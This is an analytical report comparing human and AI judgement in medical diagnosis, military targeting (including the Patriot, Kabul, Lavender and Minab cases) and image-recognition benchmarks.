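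Software that reads alone may also be close to its limit. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of one product on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found. The update brought the software closer to the radiologists but did not help it find more of the cancers they miss. Four systems tested on Norwegian data had almost the same AUC, between 0.921 and 0.928, which the researchers suggest may be a plateau.

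### Microsoft's diagnostic test

A radiologist who screens for breast cancer answers one question about one kind of image. A general doctor has to decide which questions to ask and may have to choose among thousands of diseases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a test of this wider task from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It works in three steps:

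1. The doctor or AI system reads a short summary. In one case, a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and is struggling to breathe.
2. The doctor or system asks questions and orders tests. A language model (software that learns from large amounts of text and can write replies) holds the full case file and reveals only the findings requested. If the published case lacks a requested result, the model invents one that fits the rest of the case.
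3. The doctor or system commits to a diagnosis. Another language model compares it with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system prompts one language model to work through each case in five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and the second chooses tests to tell them apart. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth flags expensive tests that add little, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

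In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the five roles, pursued a theory about antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the five roles, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly. The 21 British and American doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO was right 79.9% of the time and spent less per case than the doctors did. The doctors worked only on the 56 newest cases, which the developers had held back until they had finished the system. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory of the published answers probably does not explain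 the systems' scores.

Microsoft barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, so that they could not look up the published cases. They worked without colleagues, and all were generalists, although a hospital would normally send such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits and ask whether the fair comparison is with a single doctor or with a whole hospital team.

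In a later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, some doctors had reference materials. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that generalists were right 22% of the time without references and 36% of the time with textbooks and web searches, while MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. References closed 14 points of the 61-point gap, so the lack of them explains only a small part of the original result.

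The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), points out that the study did not include the specialists or teams who usually handle such cases. The result therefore matters most where a patient would otherwise see one generalist, such as in a remote clinic, and is much less relevant to a teaching hospital.

The published cases have another bias that references cannot correct. Every patient was ill, usually with something unusual or instructive, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. A tendency to suspect rare diseases would help on such a test but could lead to needless biopsies in an ordinary clinic. The *Science* study added 325 records of emergency admissions, and ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 80.3% of them and doctors in 46.8%. These cases are more ordinary, but patients admitted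 to hospital are still much sicker than most people who see a doctor.

### Real emergency records

Researchers in Boston had already tested a language model on emergency patients. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) began with five experiments that gave written cases to an early version of OpenAI's o1 model. Doctors had answered many of the same cases in earlier studies.

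The model's largest lead was on questions about what to do next for a patient. It scored a median of 86%, compared with 34% for doctors who could use references and internet searches. On six diagnostic cases it scored 97% and doctors scored 74%, but that difference could be due to chance. It also did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The paper claims superhuman performance in every experiment, which is a stronger claim than the last two results support.

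The emergency experiment used randomly selected patients whom Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had admitted from its emergency department. The researchers took each patient's record at three points: after a nurse's first assessment, after an emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The o1 model and two experienced hospital doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the same text.

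Two other doctors determined the correct diagnosis by reading each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits. They then scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess, they mostly answered "can't tell." The table shows how often each source's lists contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it, across 79 patients.

| Moment of assessment | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
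|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

At the first assessment, the model was ahead of one doctor by 9 patients and the other by 14. The final version of the study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used 76 patients and had similar results. According to epocrates, the model scored 67.1% at the first assessment in that version, and the doctors scored between 50.0% and 55.3%. The experiment cannot show how the model compares with emergency doctors in general, because it included only two doctors, both from one hospital and both specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine.

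### Who selected the facts?

A written case (a vignette) reflects someone's decisions about what matters. If it mentions that a patient recently travelled to Argentina, a doctor thought to ask about travel. A system that diagnoses well from such a summary might do badly with a patient who rambles or leaves out the important symptom.

Adam Rodman, a senior author on the Boston study, told NPR that the system "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", as Smithsonian Magazine reports. This answers part of the objection, since nobody had tidied the records into a teaching case. But people had still written them. The first record included a nurse's notes and presumptive diagnosis, and the later ones included the treating doctors' examinations and reasoning. The model and the two doctors read the same notes, so the experiment fairly compares how well they combined the facts,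 but not how well they would have collected them.

As in the Hodgkin's disease study, people made the observations and a machine combined them. A language model can draw on far more facts than the formula in that study and can use a nurse's notes however they were typed, but here it still depended on the nurse to notice that the patient was pale.

Microsoft's test partly addresses the objection, because the doctor or system has to request each finding. But the opening summary comes from a published case and the replies are in clinical language, so the test doesn't include patients who misunderstand a question or forget to mention a medicine.

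Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a better test because it questions patients itself. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried it with 100 patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. None had to, though one corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as a future one.

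Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's answers read each patient's chart and recorded a final diagnosis. Of the 100 patients, 98 had attended their appointments. AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of them, and its first suggestion matched it for 55. Other doctors compared AMIE's lists with those of the clinicians who treated the patients, without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in quality.

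The treating clinicians could examine the patient, which AMIE could not do. But they also received AMIE's conversation and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, so their own lists were not independent of it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested on the opinion of a clinician who might have read AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's accuracy stayed high in the 46 cases that a test did confirm, so its influence on clinicians probably does not explain the main result.

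The trial shows that a system can collect a useful history from real patients, including some who are anxious or have trouble with medical language. It shows little about emergencies, because the clinic's staff had already sent those patients elsewhere. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and required participants to use a computer or tablet instead of a phone.

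Google has since tested AMIE on video calls with actors playing patients, in a pilot reported in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026). Primary care doctors held the same kind of calls, and software scored the consultations. AMIE scored 70.4% for noticing physical signs and guiding an examination, and the doctors scored 55.0%, but the pilot was small and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. With text alone, AMIE scored only 42.5%, so much of its performance depended on images and sound. Actors can imitate a limp or breathlessness, but not a heart murmur or a swollen liver that a doctor would find by touch.

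### From a correct diagnosis to a better outcome

Patients benefit from a correct diagnosis only if it changes what happens to them. A doctor who has the wrong disease in mind may still give the right antibiotic, and a correct diagnosis of an untreatable cancer may not extend a life. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a related objection to the emergency study, noting that the model had given second opinions but had not made decisions in real time or managed patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that emergency staff often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent a case is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately.

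Microsoft's 2026 study was a simulation and also did not measure what happened to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has arranged a study with patients at Beth Israel. A capable system does not necessarily help doctors make better diagnoses. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make them more accurate.

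MASAI comes closest to answering the objection. Interval cancers are a harm in themselves, because the woman believed she was clear while the tumour grew. The trial's results make a large increase in them unlikely, even though radiologists did far less reading. Earlier detection in screening programmes has helped to reduce deaths from breast cancer, so the extra detections may save lives too, but MASAI has not measured deaths. It also tested software and radiologists working together, so any lives saved would not be evidence for removing the radiologists.

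### Where doctors still have an advantage

A single radiologist no longer appears to be better than software at finding cancers on a screening mammogram. In the British study, software caught more cancers but raised a few more false alarms. Generalist doctors are also no longer better at diagnosing a disease from a written record. Two research groups found this using different cases, and the result held when doctors could consult references. Newer and better systems than the ones in these studies are already available. According to IT之家, Microsoft's results improved mostly because the underlying language models did.

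Nobody has measured the judgement gap, the margin by which humans decide better than machines, for several of the most important decisions. These studies did not compare language models with specialists or hospital teams on the difficult cases, or test how often the systems would diagnose a serious disease in healthy people who visit a clinic. None of the trials let software alone clear or recall women in a screening programme, or let a language model direct an emergency patient's treatment.

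Doctors kept one measured advantage in the AMIE trial. AMIE wrote a plan for each patient's tests, treatment and follow-up, which neither the patient nor the treating clinician saw. Doctors who compared the plans rated the clinicians' as more practical and better value for money, but found no significant difference in safety or medical appropriateness. In the emergency researchers' study, by contrast, o1 scored far higher than doctors on what to do next in written cases. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, and they also set different tasks. The written cases had an answer key, whereas the clinicians in Boston had to choose plans that their patients could follow and the clinic could provide.

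## Do learned systems identify targets better than soldiers?

The law of war requires soldiers to sort people and objects into categories before attacking, even though they may have only seconds to decide whether someone is an enemy fighter, and that person may be trying to mislead them. Doctors, by contrast, can often order another test when they doubt a diagnosis, and their patients want them to get it right.

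### The duty of distinction

Lawyers call this duty "distinction". Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the parties to a war to direct their operations "only against military objectives". An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a school can become a military objective if fighters start using it.

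People are harder to classify. Members of many armed groups, unlike regular soldiers, do not wear uniforms, so an attacker often has to infer who is a fighter from what people carry, where they go and whom they meet. The protocol treats anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian, but it sets no probability threshold for doubt.

Civilians can also lose their protection, but only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who goes out at night to plant a bomb is a lawful target only until he gets home. An armed group member whose regular role is to fight loses protection for as long as he keeps that role.

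The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities gives the example of two civilian lorry drivers. The one who delivers ammunition to a firing position at the front is participating directly, while the one who takes it from a factory to a port is not. Both lorries are military objectives because of their cargo, but only the first driver is a lawful target in his own right. The two drivers may look identical from the air, so an observer would have to know where each was going to tell them apart.

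Fighters gain protection when they surrender, fall into enemy hands or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they neither fight on nor try to escape. Correctly classifying a fighter as a target can therefore become wrong within a second if he drops his rifle to surrender. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* quotes the ICRC's argument that protecting such people calls for "highly contextual, conduct-, intent- and causality-related legal assessments by humans".

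### Arkin's case for robots without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in the 2000s that robots could obey these rules better than soldiers do. He expected robots to be imperfect, but thought the human record was poor enough that they could still improve on it.

His main evidence was a US Army mental-health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10% admitted to needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking a non-combatant. More than a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life or to get important information, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

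| Answer in the 2006 survey | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

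Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants. Losing a member of their team also made mistreatment more likely. Arkin expected robots to avoid these abuses because they feel no anger or desire for revenge.

Trabucco and Heller list Arkin's other reasons. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait for more information even if it risks being destroyed, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It can have better sensors than human eyes and can combine information from more sources. It would also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack disregard evidence that none is coming, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did before shooting down an airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes. Arkin concluded that using such machines would be morally required if they saved innocent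 lives.

Arkin also designed software, which he called an ethical governor, to enforce the rules. Before the robot fires, the governor checks the proposed attack against prohibitions taken from the law of war and against the mission's orders. It permits the attack only if the orders require it and no prohibition applies. It then looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to bystanders. In one simulation, a drone found a group of fighters at a funeral, and the governor stopped it from firing because the cemetery was off limits.

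That simulation supplied the governor with the information that the men were fighters and the place was a cemetery. Such software could stop a robot from attacking people the robot has classified as civilians, but it cannot correct a wrong classification. The survey likewise shows that some troops mistreat people they know to be non-combatants, but not how often troops mistake a civilian for a fighter. Arkin's case is therefore strongest for preventing revenge and cruelty, and weaker for preventing the honest mistakes that Heller blames for a large share of civilian deaths.

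### Comparing machines with real soldiers

Heller and Lena Trabucco, a political scientist and lawyer, address honest mistakes by looking at how real soldiers perform. They point out that in the 1991 Gulf War, American forces destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost. Friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties. The crews who fired knew what their own side's vehicles looked like and had strong reasons not to shoot them.

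Psychologists have found several causes of such errors. Heat, noise, lack of sleep and the threat of harm impair people's performance. Tank gunners identify vehicles less accurately when they also have to operate the gun and listen to the commander. Gunners also expect to see the enemy, so they look for features that confirm an unknown vehicle is hostile. In one experiment, people who held a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too.

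Trabucco and Heller describe a case from Afghanistan in which several of these errors may have combined. American soldiers saw a group of people in an area where insurgents had attacked before. The soldiers took them for men because they wore no headscarves, and the group appeared to be carrying guns. They were women cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The soldiers killed one of them and wounded four.

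A machine would not have been tired or afraid, and carrying a weapon would not have made it see weapons. But a learned system trained on pictures of Afghan women with covered heads might still have misread the headscarves as the soldiers did, and for a similar reason. The example is good evidence that soldiers err, but Trabucco and Heller accept that it cannot show whether a machine would have done better. They conclude only that autonomous weapons will eventually outperform soldiers in some combat situations.

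They propose finding out which situations those are by splitting each legal principle into the tasks it requires, such as telling a sickle from a rifle, and measuring how well people and machines perform each one. They found no systematic comparison of this kind.

### Surrender and deception

Critics of Arkin's argument reply that the hardest tasks aren't visual. The roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote that a robot's sensors might establish that something is a human but not much else. He added that the law has no definition of a civilian precise enough to turn into code. This second objection was stronger when programmers had to write the rules by hand. A learned system can infer a definition from labelled examples, but that definition depends on how people labelled them.

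Steven Umbrello and Nathan Wood argue that recognising surrender depends on context. Trabucco and Heller disagree, arguing that the law requires only that someone "clearly" express an intention to surrender, and that a machine can learn to recognise a white flag or raised hands.

Recognising a white flag may be easier than judging who is surrendering. At Goose Green in the Falklands War of 1982, a British officer, Lieutenant Jim Barry, went forward after seeing a white flag and died when shooting broke out. Accounts differ on whether the Argentines who showed the flag also did the shooting. Barry recognised the signal correctly, but he still had to work out who was giving it and whether the others nearby had agreed to surrender. The case shows that this judgement is hard, but it isn't evidence that people make it well.

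The political scientist Armin Krishnan warned that insurgents could easily trick robots by concealing their weapons. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher answered that weaker forces have for centuries dressed as civilians to deceive human soldiers. But machines have some weaknesses of their own. Air Force Times reports that camouflage can defeat automatic targeting. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools one copy of a system can use it against every other copy, while a disguise that deceives one sentry may fail with the next.

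Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that detects weapons with nearly 95% accuracy on people passing through a doorway. A doorway is a much easier setting than a battlefield, because everyone comes through it one at a time, close to the sensor. And in a country where many civilians own rifles, finding a rifle doesn't show that its owner is a fighter.

They also suggest avoiding the hard cases by letting a weapon attack only things that are unquestionably lawful targets. This would probably reduce its errors, but people would still have to judge the hard cases, so a comparison of overall error rates would unfairly favour the machine. The restriction also helps only if the machine classifies things correctly, as American air-defence crews found in 2003.

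### Patriot missiles in 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The American crew, who had about a minute to respond, believed the software and fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

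British investigators found several causes. The jet's identification transponder, which answers a radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had probably failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the air traffic.

Ten days later, another Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's book, a commander ordered the launchers made ready, and because they were in automatic mode, they fired at once. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot had destroyed a Patriot radar after it locked on to his plane.

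The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, which was fewer than one in 20,000 friendly flights but about 18% of the combined total of nine missiles and two aircraft. Because enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights, even a tiny false-positive rate produced a large share of wrong targets.

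These incidents show that a machine can misclassify a target that a pilot flying alongside would have recognised immediately. They are weaker evidence about learned systems, because engineers wrote the Patriot's rules by hand. They also involved human failures, since designers chose the criteria and crews had learned in training to trust the software.

### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for a second attacker. They had intelligence that the attack might involve a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drone crews followed one for about eight hours and watched its driver and other men load it with containers, which the crews took for explosives. When the car parked in a courtyard, US forces destroyed it with a missile.

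The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike, partly because it believed a second explosion had confirmed there was a bomb. It admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements on the day of the strike.

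Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias and communication failures. Once the crews believed they were following a bomber, they interpreted his innocent errands as part of a plot. Said also found that the drone video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, although a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice. He recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions.

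This is a clear human error, but it supports only part of Arkin's explanation. The drone crews were not in the courtyard and did not have to shoot in self-defence. They had good cameras and most of a day. They made the mistake because of what they expected to see and the fear of another attack on the airport.

Software that detects people might have pointed out the child, but software that searched for white Corollas visiting suspicious addresses might have selected the same car faster. No one has published a test of either kind of software on the video.

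### Maven and the army's analysts

A direct comparison would give soldiers and software the same images and count the errors of both. The US military has released very few results from such tests. The best-known figures concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video with learned systems. The project has since grown into the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines images with other intelligence and helps officers plan attacks.

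Human analysts correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, according to figures from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather such as snow.

At that time, people were better at this task by about 24 percentage points, and by far more in snow. This is the clearest public evidence that humans judge better than machines in war, but it is out of date. Image recognition has improved since 2024, and a system's results in snow can change greatly once its developers add snowy pictures to the training data.

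The figures also don't cover most of the distinctions the law requires people to make. A tank is a military objective by nature, so identifying it is much easier than deciding whether a man beside a lorry is taking a direct part in hostilities. And "84% correct" doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

More recent accounts mostly describe speed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Neither figure shows whether the targets were correct.

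Results from real attacks are just as hard to interpret. In February 2024 a US Central Command official said that machine-learning software had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq, the first such public statement about particular strikes. The US military later admitted one civilian casualty. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His death doesn't establish that the software was wrong, because a strike on a correctly identified military target can also kill someone nearby.

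### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed public account of software that selects people as targets comes from Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers.

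By their account, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of the groups. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members. Belonging to a messaging group with a known fighter or often changing phones or addresses could raise the score. Officers set the score above which a person became a target and could lower it when commanders wanted more targets. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

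The officers said the army had checked a random sample of several hundred targets by hand and found that the system had identified about 90% of them correctly. The army then approved wide use of the system. Some of the people it wrongly marked were police or civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of fighters. Others had the same name as a fighter or had received a fighter's old phone. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers, which would have taught the system to look for them.

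If 10% of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, the system would have put 3,700 people on a target list by mistake. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so the system would still have correctly left about 99.8% of civilians unmarked, a higher specificity than that of any mammogram reader in the breast-screening trials.

Officers told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. This check caught some errors, because the groups have no women among their fighters, but it could not catch cases where a civilian man was misidentified because of the phone he carried.

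The Israeli army denied much of this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal conditions. The officers' account and the army's cannot both be accurate, and the data needed to check them are secret.

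Even if the 10% figure is right, we cannot tell from it whether Lavender was better or worse than people, because the officers' own checks were the standard for counting its errors. The army has also published no error rate for officers who chose targets without the system.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people who died there, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Munitions experts identified fragments of an American Tomahawk missile. Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with a US strike, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

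The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, which was a lawful target. It was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, it also gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls, all visible in satellite images by 2026. The school also had a website. But the New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US inquiry had found that the strike was based on outdated targeting data.

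The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entries. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

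Later checks could also have caught the error. US forces choose fixed targets like the base long before a war, and Albergotti explains that reviewers normally look at each one again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unknown whether anyone did so. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that the targeting software had repeatedly flagged the intelligence as old and in need of checking. Officials reportedly ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency".

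The software's part in the mistake remains disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons during the campaign. Maven worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times wrote that Claude does not create targets directly. In March, former officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame for the mistake involving the school.

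In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists the causes it gave: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline mentions only AI, which was one of several causes in the review. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not the result of an inquiry.

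AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact". Trabucco and Heller had cited the Tomahawk's guidance as an example of machine vision that far exceeds human ability. The guidance seems to have worked in Minab, but people or software had put the building in the wrong category.

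The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as describing the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and saying that US forces had acted recklessly. Human Rights Watch (2026) had similarly argued in March that attackers must take all feasible precautions even if they do not mean to hit a school. The mission reached the same legal conclusion about a strike on a sports hall and homes in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The United States denies responsibility for that strike, and the published findings do not attribute it to misclassification by either a person or software.

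Public evidence about Minab therefore shows that people neither updated nor verified a record, and that software probably passed the error on. It does not show which of the two identifies targets better, because both seem to have relied on the same outdated record. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software that someone has told to search for schools, but Maven reportedly recommended the building anyway.

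The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. According to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, an investigator from outside the command submitted a first version of the official Minab report in April. The report was still unpublished in late October.

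## Does better accuracy in tests hold in practice?

Armed forces have published few tests in which people and software label the same images, but researchers have run many with ordinary photographs. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports the best-known one, in which a Microsoft system beat a person on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each picture belonged to one of 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the official label was among five guesses. The system was wrong 4.94% of the time and the person 5.1%.

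### One person and 1,500 pictures

The human figure came from one person, who practised on other ImageNet pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures, with 13 example photographs beside each category name. The gap between 4.94% and 5.1% is about two pictures in 1,500. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move the human figure by a percentage point either way. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015), which reports this human test, also gives results for a second person, who practised less and got 12% of 258 pictures wrong.

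Many of the human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as the 120 breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed. The system was good at breeds and made no mistakes in 113 categories, but it misclassified 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. The Microsoft researchers warned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

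Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) built a stronger human baseline in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people on the categories and accepted any label that correctly described something in the picture. Five experts also reviewed the human and machine answers to 1,000 pictures, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people, and people were still better than the models at recognising objects, as opposed to animals. Shankar's team also tested the people and the models on ImageNetV2, a set of new pictures that other researchers had collected by the original procedure. People did as well on these as on the old pictures, but every model did worse.

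Part of that drop came from the scoring. Models lose 11–14% accuracy on the fresh pictures when only one label counts as correct, but *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the loss to pictures with several valid labels. About 48% of the fresh pictures have at least two, according to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). Scoring does not explain the whole drop, because Shankar's team still found one when they accepted all valid labels.

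Humans have since largely lost their lead on unfamiliar pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) distorted photographs in six ways that were unlikely to appear in models' training data, such as covering them with stickers or rebuilding them from tiny tiles of other pictures. Nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. On three of the distortions, including the stickers, the best of 58 models was far more accurate than the best student. On the other three they were about equally accurate, although the students beat every model on the most severe version of one.

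People and models still made different mistakes. Li and colleagues used a scale on which 1 means two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce. When models were compared with people, the scores fell between 0 and 0.4. The test covered only distorted photographs of common things. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, warns that strong models may do much worse on medical images, charts or pictures with unusual lighting than on everyday photographs.

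### Unfamiliar cases

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it meets in use. One model in the LAION-C study correctly sorted 99.8% of ordinary photographs but only 24.6% of those covered in stickers, a drop that could not have been predicted from the first score. After training on distorted pictures, the model correctly sorted 67.4% of the stickered photographs.

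Developers can therefore often restore accuracy once they know what has changed, so the danger is greatest before anyone notices. The British breast-screening sites noticed in time, during a trial run. Shift also harms human performance, as the students' trouble with stickers shows. But a person can say that a picture looks odd and ask for another, while a classifier will pick one of its categories unless its designers have given it a way to decline.

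### Mistakes in the answer key

A test score also depends on the accuracy of the labels used as ground truth. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that when people reassessed the labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, 3,163 pictures were left with no acceptable label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that in nearly a third of the pictures showing several objects, the official label did not name the object that people considered the main one. Models still often gave the official label for those pictures, which suggests that they had learned the labellers' habits as well as what the objects look like.

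Suppose 5% of the labels in a test are wrong. A person who is always right will score 95%, while a system that has learned the labellers' mistakes could score 100%. The system's advantage would disappear in a hospital, where a patient's health depends on the disease and not on the label. Wrong or incomplete labels can also make a system look worse than it is, as happened with the pictures that had several valid labels.

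### People who want the system to fail

A system can do well on a fixed set of test pictures and still fail against an opponent who adapts to it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) stuck black and white strips on a stop sign, which a person would still have recognised. A research classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car.

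No one could have predicted this failure from accuracy on ordinary signs, because the attackers chose the case to cause it. Camouflage and false surrenders exploit soldiers in the same way, but a trick designed for software may look harmless to the people assigned to watch for tricks.

### Rare targets

A system can also keep exactly the sensitivity and specificity it had in the test and still produce mostly false alarms, if the thing it looks for is rarer in practice. The share of alarms that are correct is

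(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

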